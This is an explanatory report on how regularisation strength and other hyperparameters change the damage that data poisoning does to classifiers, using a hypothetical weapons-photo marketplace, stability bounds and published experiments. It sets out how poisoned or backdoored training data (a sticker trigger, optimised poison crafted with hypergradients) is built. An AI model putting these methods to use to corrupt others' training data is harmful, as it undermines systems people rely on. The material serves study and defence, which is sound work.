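# Hyperparameter choice and the poisoning robustness of machine learning classifiers

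## What are hyperparameters and data poisoning?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. In machine learning, a training algorithm derives the sorting rule from labelled examples. Hyperparameters are settings that a person chooses before running the algorithm, such as the size of the model and the length of training. In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds to the training examples so that the classifier misclassifies inputs. The same malicious examples can do far more harm under some hyperparameter settings than under others.

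In a hypothetical example, an online marketplace wants to block photographs of weapons. Its engineers scrape 100,000 product pictures from the web, label each one "allowed" or "prohibited" based on its caption, and train an image classifier on the labeled pictures. They don't know who uploaded most of the pictures. An arms dealer who wants to sell on the site uploaded 1,000 of them.

### Parameters and hyperparameters

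Parameters are the numbers that training itself adjusts; an image network can have millions. Training a network goes in small steps. The algorithm takes a handful of pictures, computes a loss (a number that grows as the predictions depart from the labels), shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next handful. Hyperparameters govern this process from outside. Six of them come up again and again in work on poisoning:

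- Regularisation strength, written λ, is the weight of a penalty on large parameters.
- The learning rate sets the length of each step.
- Batch size is the number of examples behind each step.
- The number of epochs is the number of full passes through the training set.
- Depth is the number of layers in a network.
- Width is the number of units in each layer.

If 80,000 of the marketplace's pictures go into training in batches of 100, one epoch takes 800 steps. The dealer's pictures make up 1% of the whole, so each batch contains one of them on average, and over ten epochs the network trains on each of them ten times.

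Regularisation deserves a formula. In the usual set-up, training looks for the parameters w that minimise

J(w) = (average loss on the training set) + λ · Ω(w),

where Ω(w) measures how large the parameters are, commonly by the sum of their squares (L2 regularisation) or of their absolute values (L1, which drives many of them to exactly zero). At λ = 0 only the fit to the examples counts. As λ grows, the parameters shrink towards zero and the model responds less to its training data, whether those data are honest or not. Together with depth and width, λ therefore affects the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit.

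Hyperparameter choices matter a good deal even without an attack. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini et al., 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, reached 91.56% accuracy after they searched over seven of its hyperparameters. Two convolutional neural networks, the state of the art at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%.

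### How builders choose the settings

The training algorithm can't usefully choose λ by minimising J over both λ and w. The penalty can only add to J, so this would select the smallest λ allowed, whatever the data. The builder needs another criterion, and the standard one is performance on examples that the model has not trained on.

The builder therefore divides the data into three sets. The training set is used to fit the parameters. The builder trains one model per setting, scores each on the validation set, which is held out from training, and keeps the model with the best score. When many settings are compared, the best score is partly due to luck on those particular validation examples, so the builder leaves the test set untouched until the end and uses it to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance. The marketplace might split its scraped pictures into 80,000 for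 training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

The EU's AI Act makes the same division. Its definitions, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe training data as fitting a system's "learnable parameters" and validation data as tuning its "non-learnable parameters". The Act also allows the validation set to be part of the training data, which is common practice and harmless if no one has poisoned the data. But a random tenth of the marketplace's scrape would contain about 100 of the dealer's pictures, making it a contaminated validation set. The builder could instead use a trusted validation set, a smaller collection whose origin they have checked.

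Choosing settings this way is a bilevel problem, one optimisation wrapped around another:

choose λ to minimise the validation loss of w*(λ), where w*(λ) minimises J on the training set at that λ.

Here λ can stand for a whole list of hyperparameters. Each evaluation of the outer problem requires solving the inner one, which means training a model, so the search takes a lot of computation. The main methods differ in how they reduce that computation.

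Grid search tries every combination from a list. With four values for each of six hyperparameters, that means training the model 4,096 times. Franceschi and colleagues say that training ResNet-50, a standard image network, once on a small benchmark takes more than two hours on a rented cloud machine, so the full grid would take that machine most of a year. Random search picks combinations at random and often needs far fewer. If good settings fill an eighth of the search space, 23 draws will hit at least one of them with 95% probability, since 1 − (7/8)²³ is just over 0.95. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that takes little compute to run to the results so far. The model predicts how the score depends on the settings, and the search next tries a combination whose predicted score is high or still uncertain. Franceschi and colleagues credit Bayesian optimisation with raising the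 win rate of the Go program AlphaGo from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself.

Gradient methods compute the slope of the validation loss with respect to the hyperparameters (the hypergradient) and adjust the hyperparameters to reduce the loss. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, prefer this approach because approximating the hypergradient takes only a few epochs of training. They concede that it may settle in a local optimum, though restarts can mitigate this. It suits hyperparameters that vary smoothly, such as λ, better than whole-number ones, such as depth.

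Cross-validation scores hyperparameter settings but doesn't choose which ones to try. The builder cuts the data into K parts, trains the model K times with a different part held out each time, and averages the K scores. This gives a steadier estimate than a single held-out set but takes roughly K times as much computation. It doesn't protect against poisoning, because if poisoned examples are scattered through the data, every held-out part will contain some.

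Every hyperparameter search method ranks settings only by validation score, so two settings with the same score rank equally.

### Three kinds of poisoning

The standard classification sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. Much of the research literature calls availability poisoning "indiscriminate", and this report uses that term.

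An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the classifier's overall error until it is useless. The attacker needs control over some training examples and, in the simplest version, their labels. The dealer could caption pictures of rifles as garden tools and pictures of garden tools as rifles. Vassilev and colleagues note that such label flipping may require a large share of the training set to succeed. Stronger attacks compute the most damaging examples by solving a bilevel problem. The outer problem is to choose examples that maximise the trained model's error, and the inner problem is the victim's training on data that includes them. Solving it may require knowing the victim's model and data.

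A targeted attack aims to change the classifier's output on one input or a few. The dealer wants a particular photograph of a rifle to pass, but would prefer the classifier to work normally otherwise, since a broken one is likely to be inspected. A dealer who controls the labels can do this easily by uploading several near-copies of the photograph captioned as something innocent. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the clean-label version, in which the attacker may alter pictures but somebody else assigns the labels, as would happen if the marketplace paid staff to label them.

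In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses the training data to teach the model a rule that can be exploited later. The dealer puts a small yellow sticker, called the trigger, in the corner of several hundred weapon photographs and captions them all as kitchenware. A network trained on them can come to associate the sticker with "allowed", after which any weapon passes if the seller adds the sticker. Gu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2017 under the name BadNets, using a small patch on training images and a changed label. It requires more of the attacker than the other two attacks do because, besides controlling training data, someone must place the trigger on the inputs that the finished system will see. A seller who takes the product photographs can easily do this.

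(An attacker can also tamper with the parameters directly, mostly in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. Vassilev and colleagues class this separately, as model poisoning.)

Each kind of attack needs its own measure. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered, correctly labelled test inputs that the classifier gets right, is a natural measure for indiscriminate attacks. It is nearly useless for a targeted attack, because one wrong answer among 10,000 test images changes it by only 0.01 percentage points. For targeted attacks, researchers instead measure how often the attack succeeds across many targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that this average hides how much harder some targets are than others.

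Evaluating a backdoored classifier requires both its clean accuracy and its backdoor success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. (Some papers call the latter "backdoor accuracy", although a high value is bad for the defender.) Suppose the marketplace's classifier scores 96% on ordinary pictures and accepts 480 of 500 weapon photographs with the sticker. Its clean accuracy and backdoor success rate are then both 96%, which means it works well on ordinary pictures but fails almost completely on those with the trigger.

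The remaining number is the poisoning fraction, the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Fractions from different papers may not be directly comparable, because adding 50 malicious examples to 100 honest ones gives a fraction of a third, while overwriting 50 of the 100 gives a half.

### How realistic is the threat?

Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning a working system is difficult in the real world, and they document few cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. At about the same time, attackers tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter by sending it millions of emails. Another campaign fed altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept updating themselves on data that outsiders sent in. The marketplace is less exposed because it scrapes once and trains once.

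The marketplace is still exposed to poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists web scraping among the routes by which poisoned data can enter a training set, along with open datasets and commercial data vendors. The best-known demonstration involves scraped pictures. Large image datasets often consist of links, and some of the linked domains expire. *SAGE* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues showed that someone who bought expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of the image datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Nobody is known to have done so on that occasion. That share is 40,000 pictures in a dataset of 400 million, and would be ten in the marketplace's scrape.

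Many experiments assume much larger fractions of poison and attackers who know everything about their victim. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge is unrealistic in most cases but defend the assumption as a way to find the worst case. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which studies models that predict quantities instead of categories, argues that large fractions are realistic where the data come from sensors or other connected devices that an intruder can take over. That seems plausible for a factory but less so for a broad web scrape, where results at 20% or 30% poison are better read as stress tests than as forecasts.

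### Three questions to keep apart

Whether hyperparameters affect robustness to poisoning is at least three separate questions, and an experiment that answers one may not answer the others.

To test whether a hyperparameter affects how much poisoning harms a model, an experimenter keeps the poisoned training set fixed, trains on it at several values of the hyperparameter, and compares the damage. Each value also needs a control run without poison, because a setting can lower accuracy by itself. Suppose poisoning lowers the accuracy of the marketplace's classifier from 96% to 84% with a small λ, and from 88% to 85% with a large λ. The large λ reduces the damage from twelve points to three, but it makes the classifier only one point more accurate under attack and eight points less accurate if the dealer doesn't attack.

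Poisoning can change the λ a builder chooses, because in practice builders tune λ on the data at hand, which may include the attacker's points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues criticise earlier attack studies for holding hyperparameters constant however much poison they injected, which they argue makes classifiers look more fragile than they are. When they instead let λ adapt to the poisoned data, using a small trusted validation set, the chosen λ rose with the number of poisoned points. They tested only logistic regression and neural networks on small image benchmarks, so the pattern may not hold for other models or data. Still, a robustness figure measured at a fixed λ applies to a classifier whose builder never retunes it.

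Whether the builder can see the damage while choosing hyperparameters depends on the attack and on the validation set. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy across the board, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. A trusted validation set will show the drop, so a search can avoid the settings that suffer most. A validation set cut from the scrape is less reliable because some of its labels came from the dealer. Even a trusted set does not directly help against a backdoor. None of its pictures carries the yellow sticker, so a setting with a backdoor success rate of 5% can have exactly the same validation score as one with 95%.

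## Why does regularisation limit the effect of a few poisoned points?

Training stops where the pull of the examples on the parameters balances the pull of the penalty. Adding a poisoned example upsets that balance, and the parameters move until they reach a new one. They move less when the other examples and the penalty hold them more firmly in place. In a toy problem, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained logistic regression on 16 points from each of two classes, then added one mislabelled point where it would do the most harm. Without regularisation, the boundary between the classes moved far. With a strong L2 penalty, it shifted only slightly, and the error stayed much the same wherever they put the point.

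### The shift caused by one added example

For n honest examples, the L2-regularised objective is

J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓ(zᵢ, w) is the loss on example zᵢ and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The ½ is there to cancel the 2 that comes from differentiating a square. (A λ of 0.2 with the ½ is the same penalty as a λ of 0.1 without it.)

Call the minimiser ŵ. The slope of J is zero there:

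(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, ŵ) + λŵ = 0,

where the gradient ∇ℓ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Now the attacker adds a point z_p, which also gets weight 1/n. The minimiser moves to ŵ + Δ, where the slope, including the new term, must again be zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, ŵ + Δ) + λ(ŵ + Δ) + (1/n) ∇ℓ(z_p, ŵ + Δ) = 0.

If Δ is small, the first two terms together move away from zero by about (H + λI)Δ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how fast the slope changes as the parameters move, and I is the identity matrix. Replacing the poisoned point's gradient by its value at ŵ and solving for Δ gives

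Δ ≈ −(1/n) (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_p, ŵ).

(This keeps the divisor at n. Averaging over n + 1 examples instead would make the penalty slightly heavier relative to the honest losses, which adds λŵ to the gradient.)

Statisticians have used this formula, the influence function, since the 1970s and 80s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute it for modern models. The factor 1/n means that the new point has less effect when the training set is larger. The gradient is large when the current model fits the point badly. In logistic regression it is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the class other than the point's recorded label, so a mislabelled example has the most effect when the model confidently predicts its true class.

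λ enters through the inverse matrix. Take a direction in parameter space along which the average loss has curvature h (an eigenvector of H, with eigenvalue h). Along it, the inverse simply divides by h + λ, so the shift is proportional to 1/(h + λ). Suppose λ is 0.1. Where h = 1, the penalty raises the divisor from 1 to 1.1 and makes the shift 9% smaller. Where h = 0.01, it raises the divisor from 0.01 to 0.11 and makes the shift 91% smaller.

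Curvature is high where many honest examples constrain a combination of parameters and low where few do. The penalty therefore helps most where curvature is low, which is also where an attacker can achieve most with one example. Koh and Liang's attack exploited such directions. They trained the last layer of an image network to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 pictures, then altered training pictures imperceptibly to make the model misclassify one chosen test picture. Altering one training picture was enough for 57% of the 591 test pictures that the model had classified correctly, and altering ten was enough for all but one. Koh and Liang observed that the alterations moved the training pictures in a direction in which the others varied little. They didn't measure how much a larger λ would have protected the model.

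The formula is also only an approximation, and it assumes a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that it closely predicted the effect of removing an example and retraining. On a small convolutional network, which violates the assumption, predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86. To reach that correlation, they had to add 0.01 · I to the Hessian, which is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) stresses how much the formula depends on strict convexity and on positive curvature in every direction. For deep networks, the formula is better used to explain the mechanism than to calculate the damage.

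### A bound that covers malicious examples

There is also a proof for convex losses. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a training algorithm uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one example, from any training set, changes the loss on any input by at most β. This definition covers poisoning because it includes training sets written by an attacker, although Bousquet and Elisseeff were mainly interested in the randomness of honest sampling.

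Their bound needs two constants. The loss may change at most σ times as fast as the classifier's score, and, for a linear classifier, no input vector may be longer than κ. Then

β ≤ σ²κ² / (λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff write the penalty without the ½, so their version reads σ²κ²/(2λn).

For a linear classifier, the penalty gives J a curvature of at least λ in every direction. A single example contributes a slope of at most σκ/n, so removing it moves the minimiser by at most σκ/(λn). This changes any score by at most σκ²/(λn) and any loss by at most σ²κ²/(λn). These bounds correspond to the worst case of the influence formula, in which h = 0 and only the penalty contributes curvature.

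Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so the bound doubles to 2σ²κ²/(λn). Suppose the marketplace trains a linear classifier on its 80,000 pictures, with inputs scaled so that κ = 1 and λ set to 0.01. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero when a score is on the correct side by at least 1 and rises with slope 1 below that, so σ = 1. Replacing one picture can then change any score by at most 2/(0.01 × 80,000) = 0.0025, which is negligible.

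The dealer, however, controls 1% of the pictures. Replace a share f of the training set one example at a time, and each of the fn replacements obeys the bound. Together they can change the loss by at most

fn · 2σ²κ²/(λn) = 2σ²κ²f/λ.

For the dealer's 800 pictures, the bound is 800 × 0.0025 = 2, enough to turn a confident score of +1 into an equally confident −1. Because n cancels, the bound would still be 2 with eight million training pictures if the dealer supplied 1% of them. More data dilute a fixed number of poisoned examples, but not a fixed fraction. A builder with more data also usually chooses a smaller λ, which loosens the bound.

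This is an upper bound on the damage, and it is probably loose for most attacks. If the attacker can submit inputs of any size, no finite κ exists and the bound doesn't apply, so clipping or rescaling the inputs is part of the protection. The bound also covers scores and losses but not labels, because any change in the scores, however small, can flip the label of an input close enough to the boundary. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss just counts errors, β must be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only for an algorithm that ignores its data.

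Raising λ to 0.1 would cut the bound for the dealer's 1% from 2 to 0.2, but it would also shrink the scores that the honest examples produce, so the smaller bound doesn't mean a tenfold gain in safety. When λ is very large, the parameters are close to 1/λ times the average of label × input, so the poisoned and honest contributions shrink in proportion as λ grows. The predicted label depends only on the sign of the score, so the poison's effect on it depends on the size of its contribution relative to the honest one.

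### One poisoned point and ten

This is easy to calculate for a least-squares classifier, which treats the labels as the numbers +1 and −1, fits them by minimising squared error, and classifies by the sign of the score. Suppose +1 means "prohibited", −1 means "allowed", and there are 100 unpoisoned pictures with two features each. The first feature equals the label. The second is 0.1 or −0.1 and is uncorrelated with the label. If X has one row per picture and y holds the labels, then XᵀX is diag(100, 1) and Xᵀy is (100, 0).

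The classifier minimises ½‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖², and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

This example sums the losses instead of averaging them, so λ = 100 here corresponds to λ = 1 in the averaged form. Without poison, w₂ is zero at every λ.

The dealer now adds k copies of the point (0, 3) with the label −1. Each copy adds 9 to the second diagonal entry of XᵀX and −3 to the second entry of Xᵀy, so

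w₁ = 100/(100 + λ) and w₂ = −3k/(1 + 9k + λ).

The ratio |w₂/w₁| measures how far the poison has tilted the boundary.

| Poisoned points | λ = 0 | λ = 100 | Limit as λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.055 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The single poisoned point has high leverage, meaning it lies far out in a direction where the other data hardly vary. It is 30 times as far out along the second feature as any unpoisoned picture. Without a penalty (λ = 0), it tilts the boundary by 0.30, but with λ = 100 the tilt is about 0.055. If the dealer then submits a weapon with features (1, 4), its score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 at λ = 0, so the classifier allows it. At λ = 100 the score rises to 0.50 − 0.11 = 0.39, and the classifier blocks it.

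With ten poisoned points, the penalty gives almost no protection. The weapon's score at λ = 100 is 0.50 − 0.63 = −0.13, and no larger λ would block it, because the tilt never falls below 0.30 and any tilt above 0.25 lets this weapon through. The ten points add curvature of their own, which raises the second diagonal entry to 91, close to the first entry's 100. The penalty therefore shrinks both weights by about half and leaves their ratio nearly unchanged.

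At eleven poisoned points, the two entries are equal and λ has no effect on the tilt. Beyond eleven, a larger λ makes the tilt worse because the penalty shrinks the honest weight proportionally more than the poisoned one. Regularisation therefore reduces the effect of high-leverage points only when there are few of them.

In every cell of the table, the classifier still labels all 100 clean pictures correctly, because their second feature is too small to change the label. The builder could not detect the poisoning from clean accuracy.

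The example also shows that the influence formula can be inaccurate without a penalty. For one poisoned point at λ = 0, the formula predicts a w₂ of −3, ten times the actual −0.3, because it uses only the curvature of the honest data, which is 1, and omits the 9 that the poisoned point adds. At λ = 100, it predicts −0.030 and the actual value is −0.027. Koh and Liang warn that influence functions depend on the model not changing too much, which a strong penalty helps to ensure.

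### The cost on clean data

Suppose the single point (0, 3), labelled "allowed", were a legitimate example, the only picture of an unusual garden tool. The arithmetic would be the same, so at λ = 100 the classifier would give the tool's distinguishing feature about a tenth of the weight it would have had without a penalty. A λ large enough to suppress one malicious outlier also suppresses what the model could have learned from a single rare but legitimate example.

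When features are uncorrelated, as they are here, the penalty in least squares multiplies each weight by h/(h + λ), where h is the diagonal entry of XᵀX for that feature. With λ = 100, the first feature keeps half of its weight, which is harmless because the signs of the scores don't change. A second feature with h = 1 would keep about 1% of its weight, even if it were just as informative as the first. The classifier would then misclassify every input that the second feature should have decided. This is underfitting, which happens when a model is too constrained to capture real patterns in the data.

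Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that a stable algorithm cannot simply minimise training error and must accept a significant number of errors on its training set. As λ approaches infinity, the classifier becomes perfectly stable but useless. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off in their experiments, where the largest fixed λ held up well under heavy poisoning but reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

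### Why the L1 penalty lacks the guarantee

The stability bound relies on the curvature that the squared penalty adds in every direction. The L1 penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, doesn't add this curvature. Its graph for a single parameter is a V, so along the straight sides the curvature stays at h instead of rising to h + λ.

When features are duplicated, one poisoned example can sharply change the weights that an L1-regularised algorithm chooses. Suppose a dataset records barrel length twice, so that two columns agree in every honest example, and the best fit gives the pair a total weight of 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, but the L2 penalty is smallest at (½, ½), so an L2 algorithm chooses those weights. Now an attacker adds one example in which the copies disagree, with features (0, 1) and a target of 0. An L1 algorithm that had chosen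 (0, 1) can switch to (1, 0), which fits the new example perfectly, fits the honest examples equally well and has the same penalty. The change is equally large whether there are ten honest examples or a million.

In *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor prove that the Lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty, isn't uniformly stable. They duplicate every feature and add one example that separates the copies. With that example in the training set, the model's error on it is zero. Without it, the Lasso can put its weights on the other copy, and the error can be as large as any that the Lasso could make on the unduplicated problem. So the stability constant doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, whereas for L2 it falls as 1/n. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012), by the same researchers, extends the result to any algorithm that reliably sets parameters to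 zero.

L1 can still offer some protection. The proof uses a dataset built to produce a tie between equally good solutions, and real features are seldom exact copies. Xu and colleagues also prove that the Lasso minimises the worst-case training error when an adversary may perturb each feature column by a limited amount, although this form of robustness doesn't stop the weights from moving when an example changes. The difference between the penalties may be small in practice. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tuned λ on trusted data, L1 reduced the damage about as much as L2.

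### Reading the C of a support vector machine

Many poisoning experiments use support vector machines (SVMs), and their regularisation setting runs the other way. A linear SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ · scoreᵢ),

where the sum is the total hinge loss. C multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so a large C means weak regularisation. Dividing the whole expression by Cn turns it into the averaged form, with λ = 1/(Cn). (Without the ½ in the penalty, λ = 1/(2Cn).) Raising C from 1 to 100 therefore cuts λ by a factor of 100.

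C also limits how much any one training example, clean or poisoned, can contribute directly to the model. The trained w is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and no input's weight can exceed C in size.

Because λ = 1/(Cn), λ shrinks as the training set grows if C is held fixed. If C stays at 1 while the training set grows from 1,000 to 80,000 pictures, λ becomes 80 times smaller. Substituting 1/(Cn) for λ in the bound for one replaced example gives 2Cκ², which does not depend on n. (Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the bound for an SVM without the constant offset that most implementations add to the score.) At a fixed poisoning fraction f, the bound for all fn replaced examples is 2Cκ²fn, which grows with the dataset.

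## How much does tuned regularisation help against a worst-case attacker?

A stability bound sets an upper limit on the damage that poisoning can do, but real attacks may do much less. Researchers measure the damage by computing the most harmful examples they can find, training a model on them and counting its errors. Regularisation looked like a poor defence in early experiments of this kind, but it looked considerably better once researchers let λ change in response to the poison.

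### An attack on malware detectors

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three classifiers that detect malicious PDF files: the Lasso, ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty), and the elastic net, which mixes the Lasso and ridge penalties, here with equal weight. The features were counts of 114 keywords in each file. The researchers capped every count at 20, because otherwise an attacker could repeat a keyword thousands of times and move the model as far as they liked.

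They trained on 300 files and added up to 75 poisoned ones, so at most 20% of the training set was poisoned. To craft the poison, they gave each added file a fixed label and computed how the regularised loss on clean data would change if the file's features shifted slightly. They then moved the features in the direction that raised the loss and refitted the model. They cycled through the added files this way until the loss stopped rising.

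At 20% poison, the Lasso's error rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did only slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less harm, so most of the damage came from optimising the attack.

The poison also changed which features the models relied on. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues took the k features with the largest weights before and after the attack, counted the number r that the two sets shared, and computed Kuncheva's consistency index,

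I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where d is the total number of features. The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for sets that overlap only by chance. Two random choices of 30 features out of 114 share about eight, for example, and r = 8 gives an index of 0.005. Less than 5% poison, or about 15 files, was enough to make the Lasso's choice of features almost random.

Ridge regression kept its features more consistently, perhaps because it spreads weight more evenly and so depends less on any one training file. Xiao and colleagues also suggest why the Lasso was vulnerable despite its reputation for robustness. An L1 penalty reduces the effect of random noise, which has no preferred direction, whereas an attacker pushes consistently in one direction.

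They tried a range of values for λ and kept the best. They don't say whether they chose λ again after adding poison, but their formula for improving the poison treats λ as a constant.

### A builder who retunes

In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) objected in particular to the malware experiment's fixed hyperparameters. In a toy problem, they placed the poisoned point at many positions and, for each one, searched for the λ with the lowest error on 64 clean validation points. The best λ was much larger where the poisoned point could do the most harm.

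To test the objection, they needed an attacker who takes the builder's retuning into account. They wrote the contest as a bilevel problem whose outer part has two opposing players:

min over λ, max over P, of L(D_val, w\*), where w\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ P, λ, w).

Here P is the set of poisoned points, D_tr the remaining training data and D_val a trusted validation set.

| | Chooses | Wants | Loss measured on |
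|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | parameters w | lowest regularised loss | poisoned training set |
| Builder | λ | lowest loss | trusted validation set |
| Attacker | features of the poisoned points | highest loss | the same trusted validation set |

The attacker knows the honest training data, the model, the loss function and the trusted validation set, but can't alter the validation set. The labels of the poisoned points stay fixed, and their features must remain within a legal range, such as valid pixel values. This is the sense in which the attacker is "worst-case". (In the more general form of the problem, the attacker can pursue some other goal, such as errors on a few chosen inputs.)

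Read literally, the formula has the builder choose λ first and the attacker respond. In the marketplace the attacker moves first, because the dealer uploads pictures before the engineers tune anything. With full information, moving second is never a disadvantage, so the validation loss can't be higher in the marketplace's order than in the formula's. The solution method avoids the question of order by looking for a saddle point, where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

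### How to compute the two slopes

Both players need to know how the validation loss would change if they adjusted their own variables. For the attacker's features X, the exact slope is

∇_X A = −(∇_X∇_w L)ᵀ (∇²_w L)⁻¹ ∇_w A,

where A is the validation loss and L the training loss. The inverse Hessian in the middle is the same one that appears in the influence function. The formula for λ has the same form. But computing the inverse directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, and the formula holds only when training has run to convergence.

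Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore use reverse-mode differentiation, which works backwards through a training run of limited length:

1. Train for T steps, where each step sets w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇_w L(w_t) and η is the learning rate. Store the parameters after every step.
2. Compute a, the slope of the validation loss with respect to the final parameters w_T. Set two running totals, g_X and g_λ, to zero.
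3. Go back through the steps from the last to the first. At each one, subtract η(∇_X∇_w L(w_t))ᵀa from g_X and η(∇_λ∇_w L(w_t))ᵀa from g_λ. Then replace a with (I − η∇²_w L(w_t))a, which carries the slope back to the previous set of parameters.

At the end, g_X and g_λ are the hypergradients for the attacker and the builder. The procedure doesn't need to store the Hessian because it uses only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

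For example, suppose training fits a single parameter w to two values, a clean 1 and a poisoned x, which is currently 3. The training loss is ¼(w − 1)² + ¼(w − x)² + (λ/2)w², and its slope is (1 + λ)w − (1 + x)/2. The correct value of w according to the trusted data is 1, so the validation loss is ½(w − 1)². With λ = 0, η = 0.5 and a starting value of w = 0, two training steps take w to 1 and then to 1.5, which makes a = 0.5.

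Going back over the second step, where w was 1, adds 0.5 × ½ × 0.5 = 0.125 to g_x and subtracts 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 from g_λ. Then a halves to 0.25. Going back over the first step, where w was 0, adds another 0.0625 to g_x and leaves g_λ unchanged. The totals are g_x = 0.1875 and g_λ = −0.25. The attacker therefore raises x to increase the loss, and the builder raises λ to reduce it.

Full training would have taken w to 2 and given slopes of 0.5 and −2. Stopping after two steps therefore gives both slopes the right sign but underestimates their magnitudes. Longer runs give better estimates but can also overfit the outer variables to the validation set, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warn.

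A forward method could compute the same slopes by tracking the effect of every outer variable during training. Its running time grows with the number of those variables, and here there are hundreds of thousands, because every pixel of every poisoned picture is one. The reverse method's running time doesn't depend on that number, but it needs memory to store the parameters from every step.

### Updating the poison and λ together

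Carnerero-Cano and colleagues start a batch of poisoned examples by copying 350 training pictures at random, flipping their labels and writing them over 350 clean examples. In each round, they reset the model's parameters, run the reverse procedure, move the poisoned pixels in the direction that raises the validation loss, and move λ in the direction that lowers it. Any pixel or λ that leaves its permitted range is set to the nearest limit.

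After 120 to 180 rounds, depending on the dataset and model, they freeze that batch, reset λ and begin on the next 350 pictures. Five batches replace 1,750 of the 5,000 training examples, or 35%. For the neural networks, they draw new random starting parameters in every round so that the poison isn't specific to one initialisation.

### Four ways to set the penalty

The 2023 experiments used three two-class tasks: telling 0 from 8 in MNIST (handwritten digits), trousers from pullovers in Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each task had 5,000 training examples and a trusted validation set of 500 examples, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked logistic regression and neural networks with two hidden layers, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

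They compared four settings and computed separate poison for each:

- no penalty
- a λ chosen by five-fold cross-validation on clean data, which they consider close to what Xiao and colleagues did
- a large fixed λ
- a learned λ, which the builder adjusts on the trusted set while the attacker adjusts the poison.

The experiments on the networks leave out the λ tuned on clean data, because searching for a separate λ for each layer would have taken too much computation.

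The large L2 penalties for logistic regression had a weight of 1,000 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. These weights probably apply to a loss summed over all examples, which would explain why they are so much larger than a λ of 0.1. If the loss were an average, a learning rate of 0.1 would make the penalty multiply the parameters by 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −99 at every step, and training would diverge. Dividing by 5,000 examples gives more ordinary weights of 0.2 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10.

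### What the learned penalty achieved

Without a penalty, the attack substantially raised the test error of logistic regression on all three tasks. The λ tuned on clean data gave little protection, which makes sense because clean data seldom need a strong penalty. In the smaller 2020 experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues searched for the clean-data λ only up to about 2.7 because they had found that larger values did no better. The learned λ for MNIST could rise as high as 200.

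The large fixed λ had the opposite problem: it limited the damage but cost accuracy on clean data, most of all on CIFAR-10.

With the learned λ, error was about as low on clean data as with no penalty, and about as low under heavy poisoning as with the large fixed penalty. The networks showed the same pattern. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that regularisation made a bigger difference in the networks than in logistic regression, which they attribute to the greater freedom a network gives an attacker to reshape the decision boundary.

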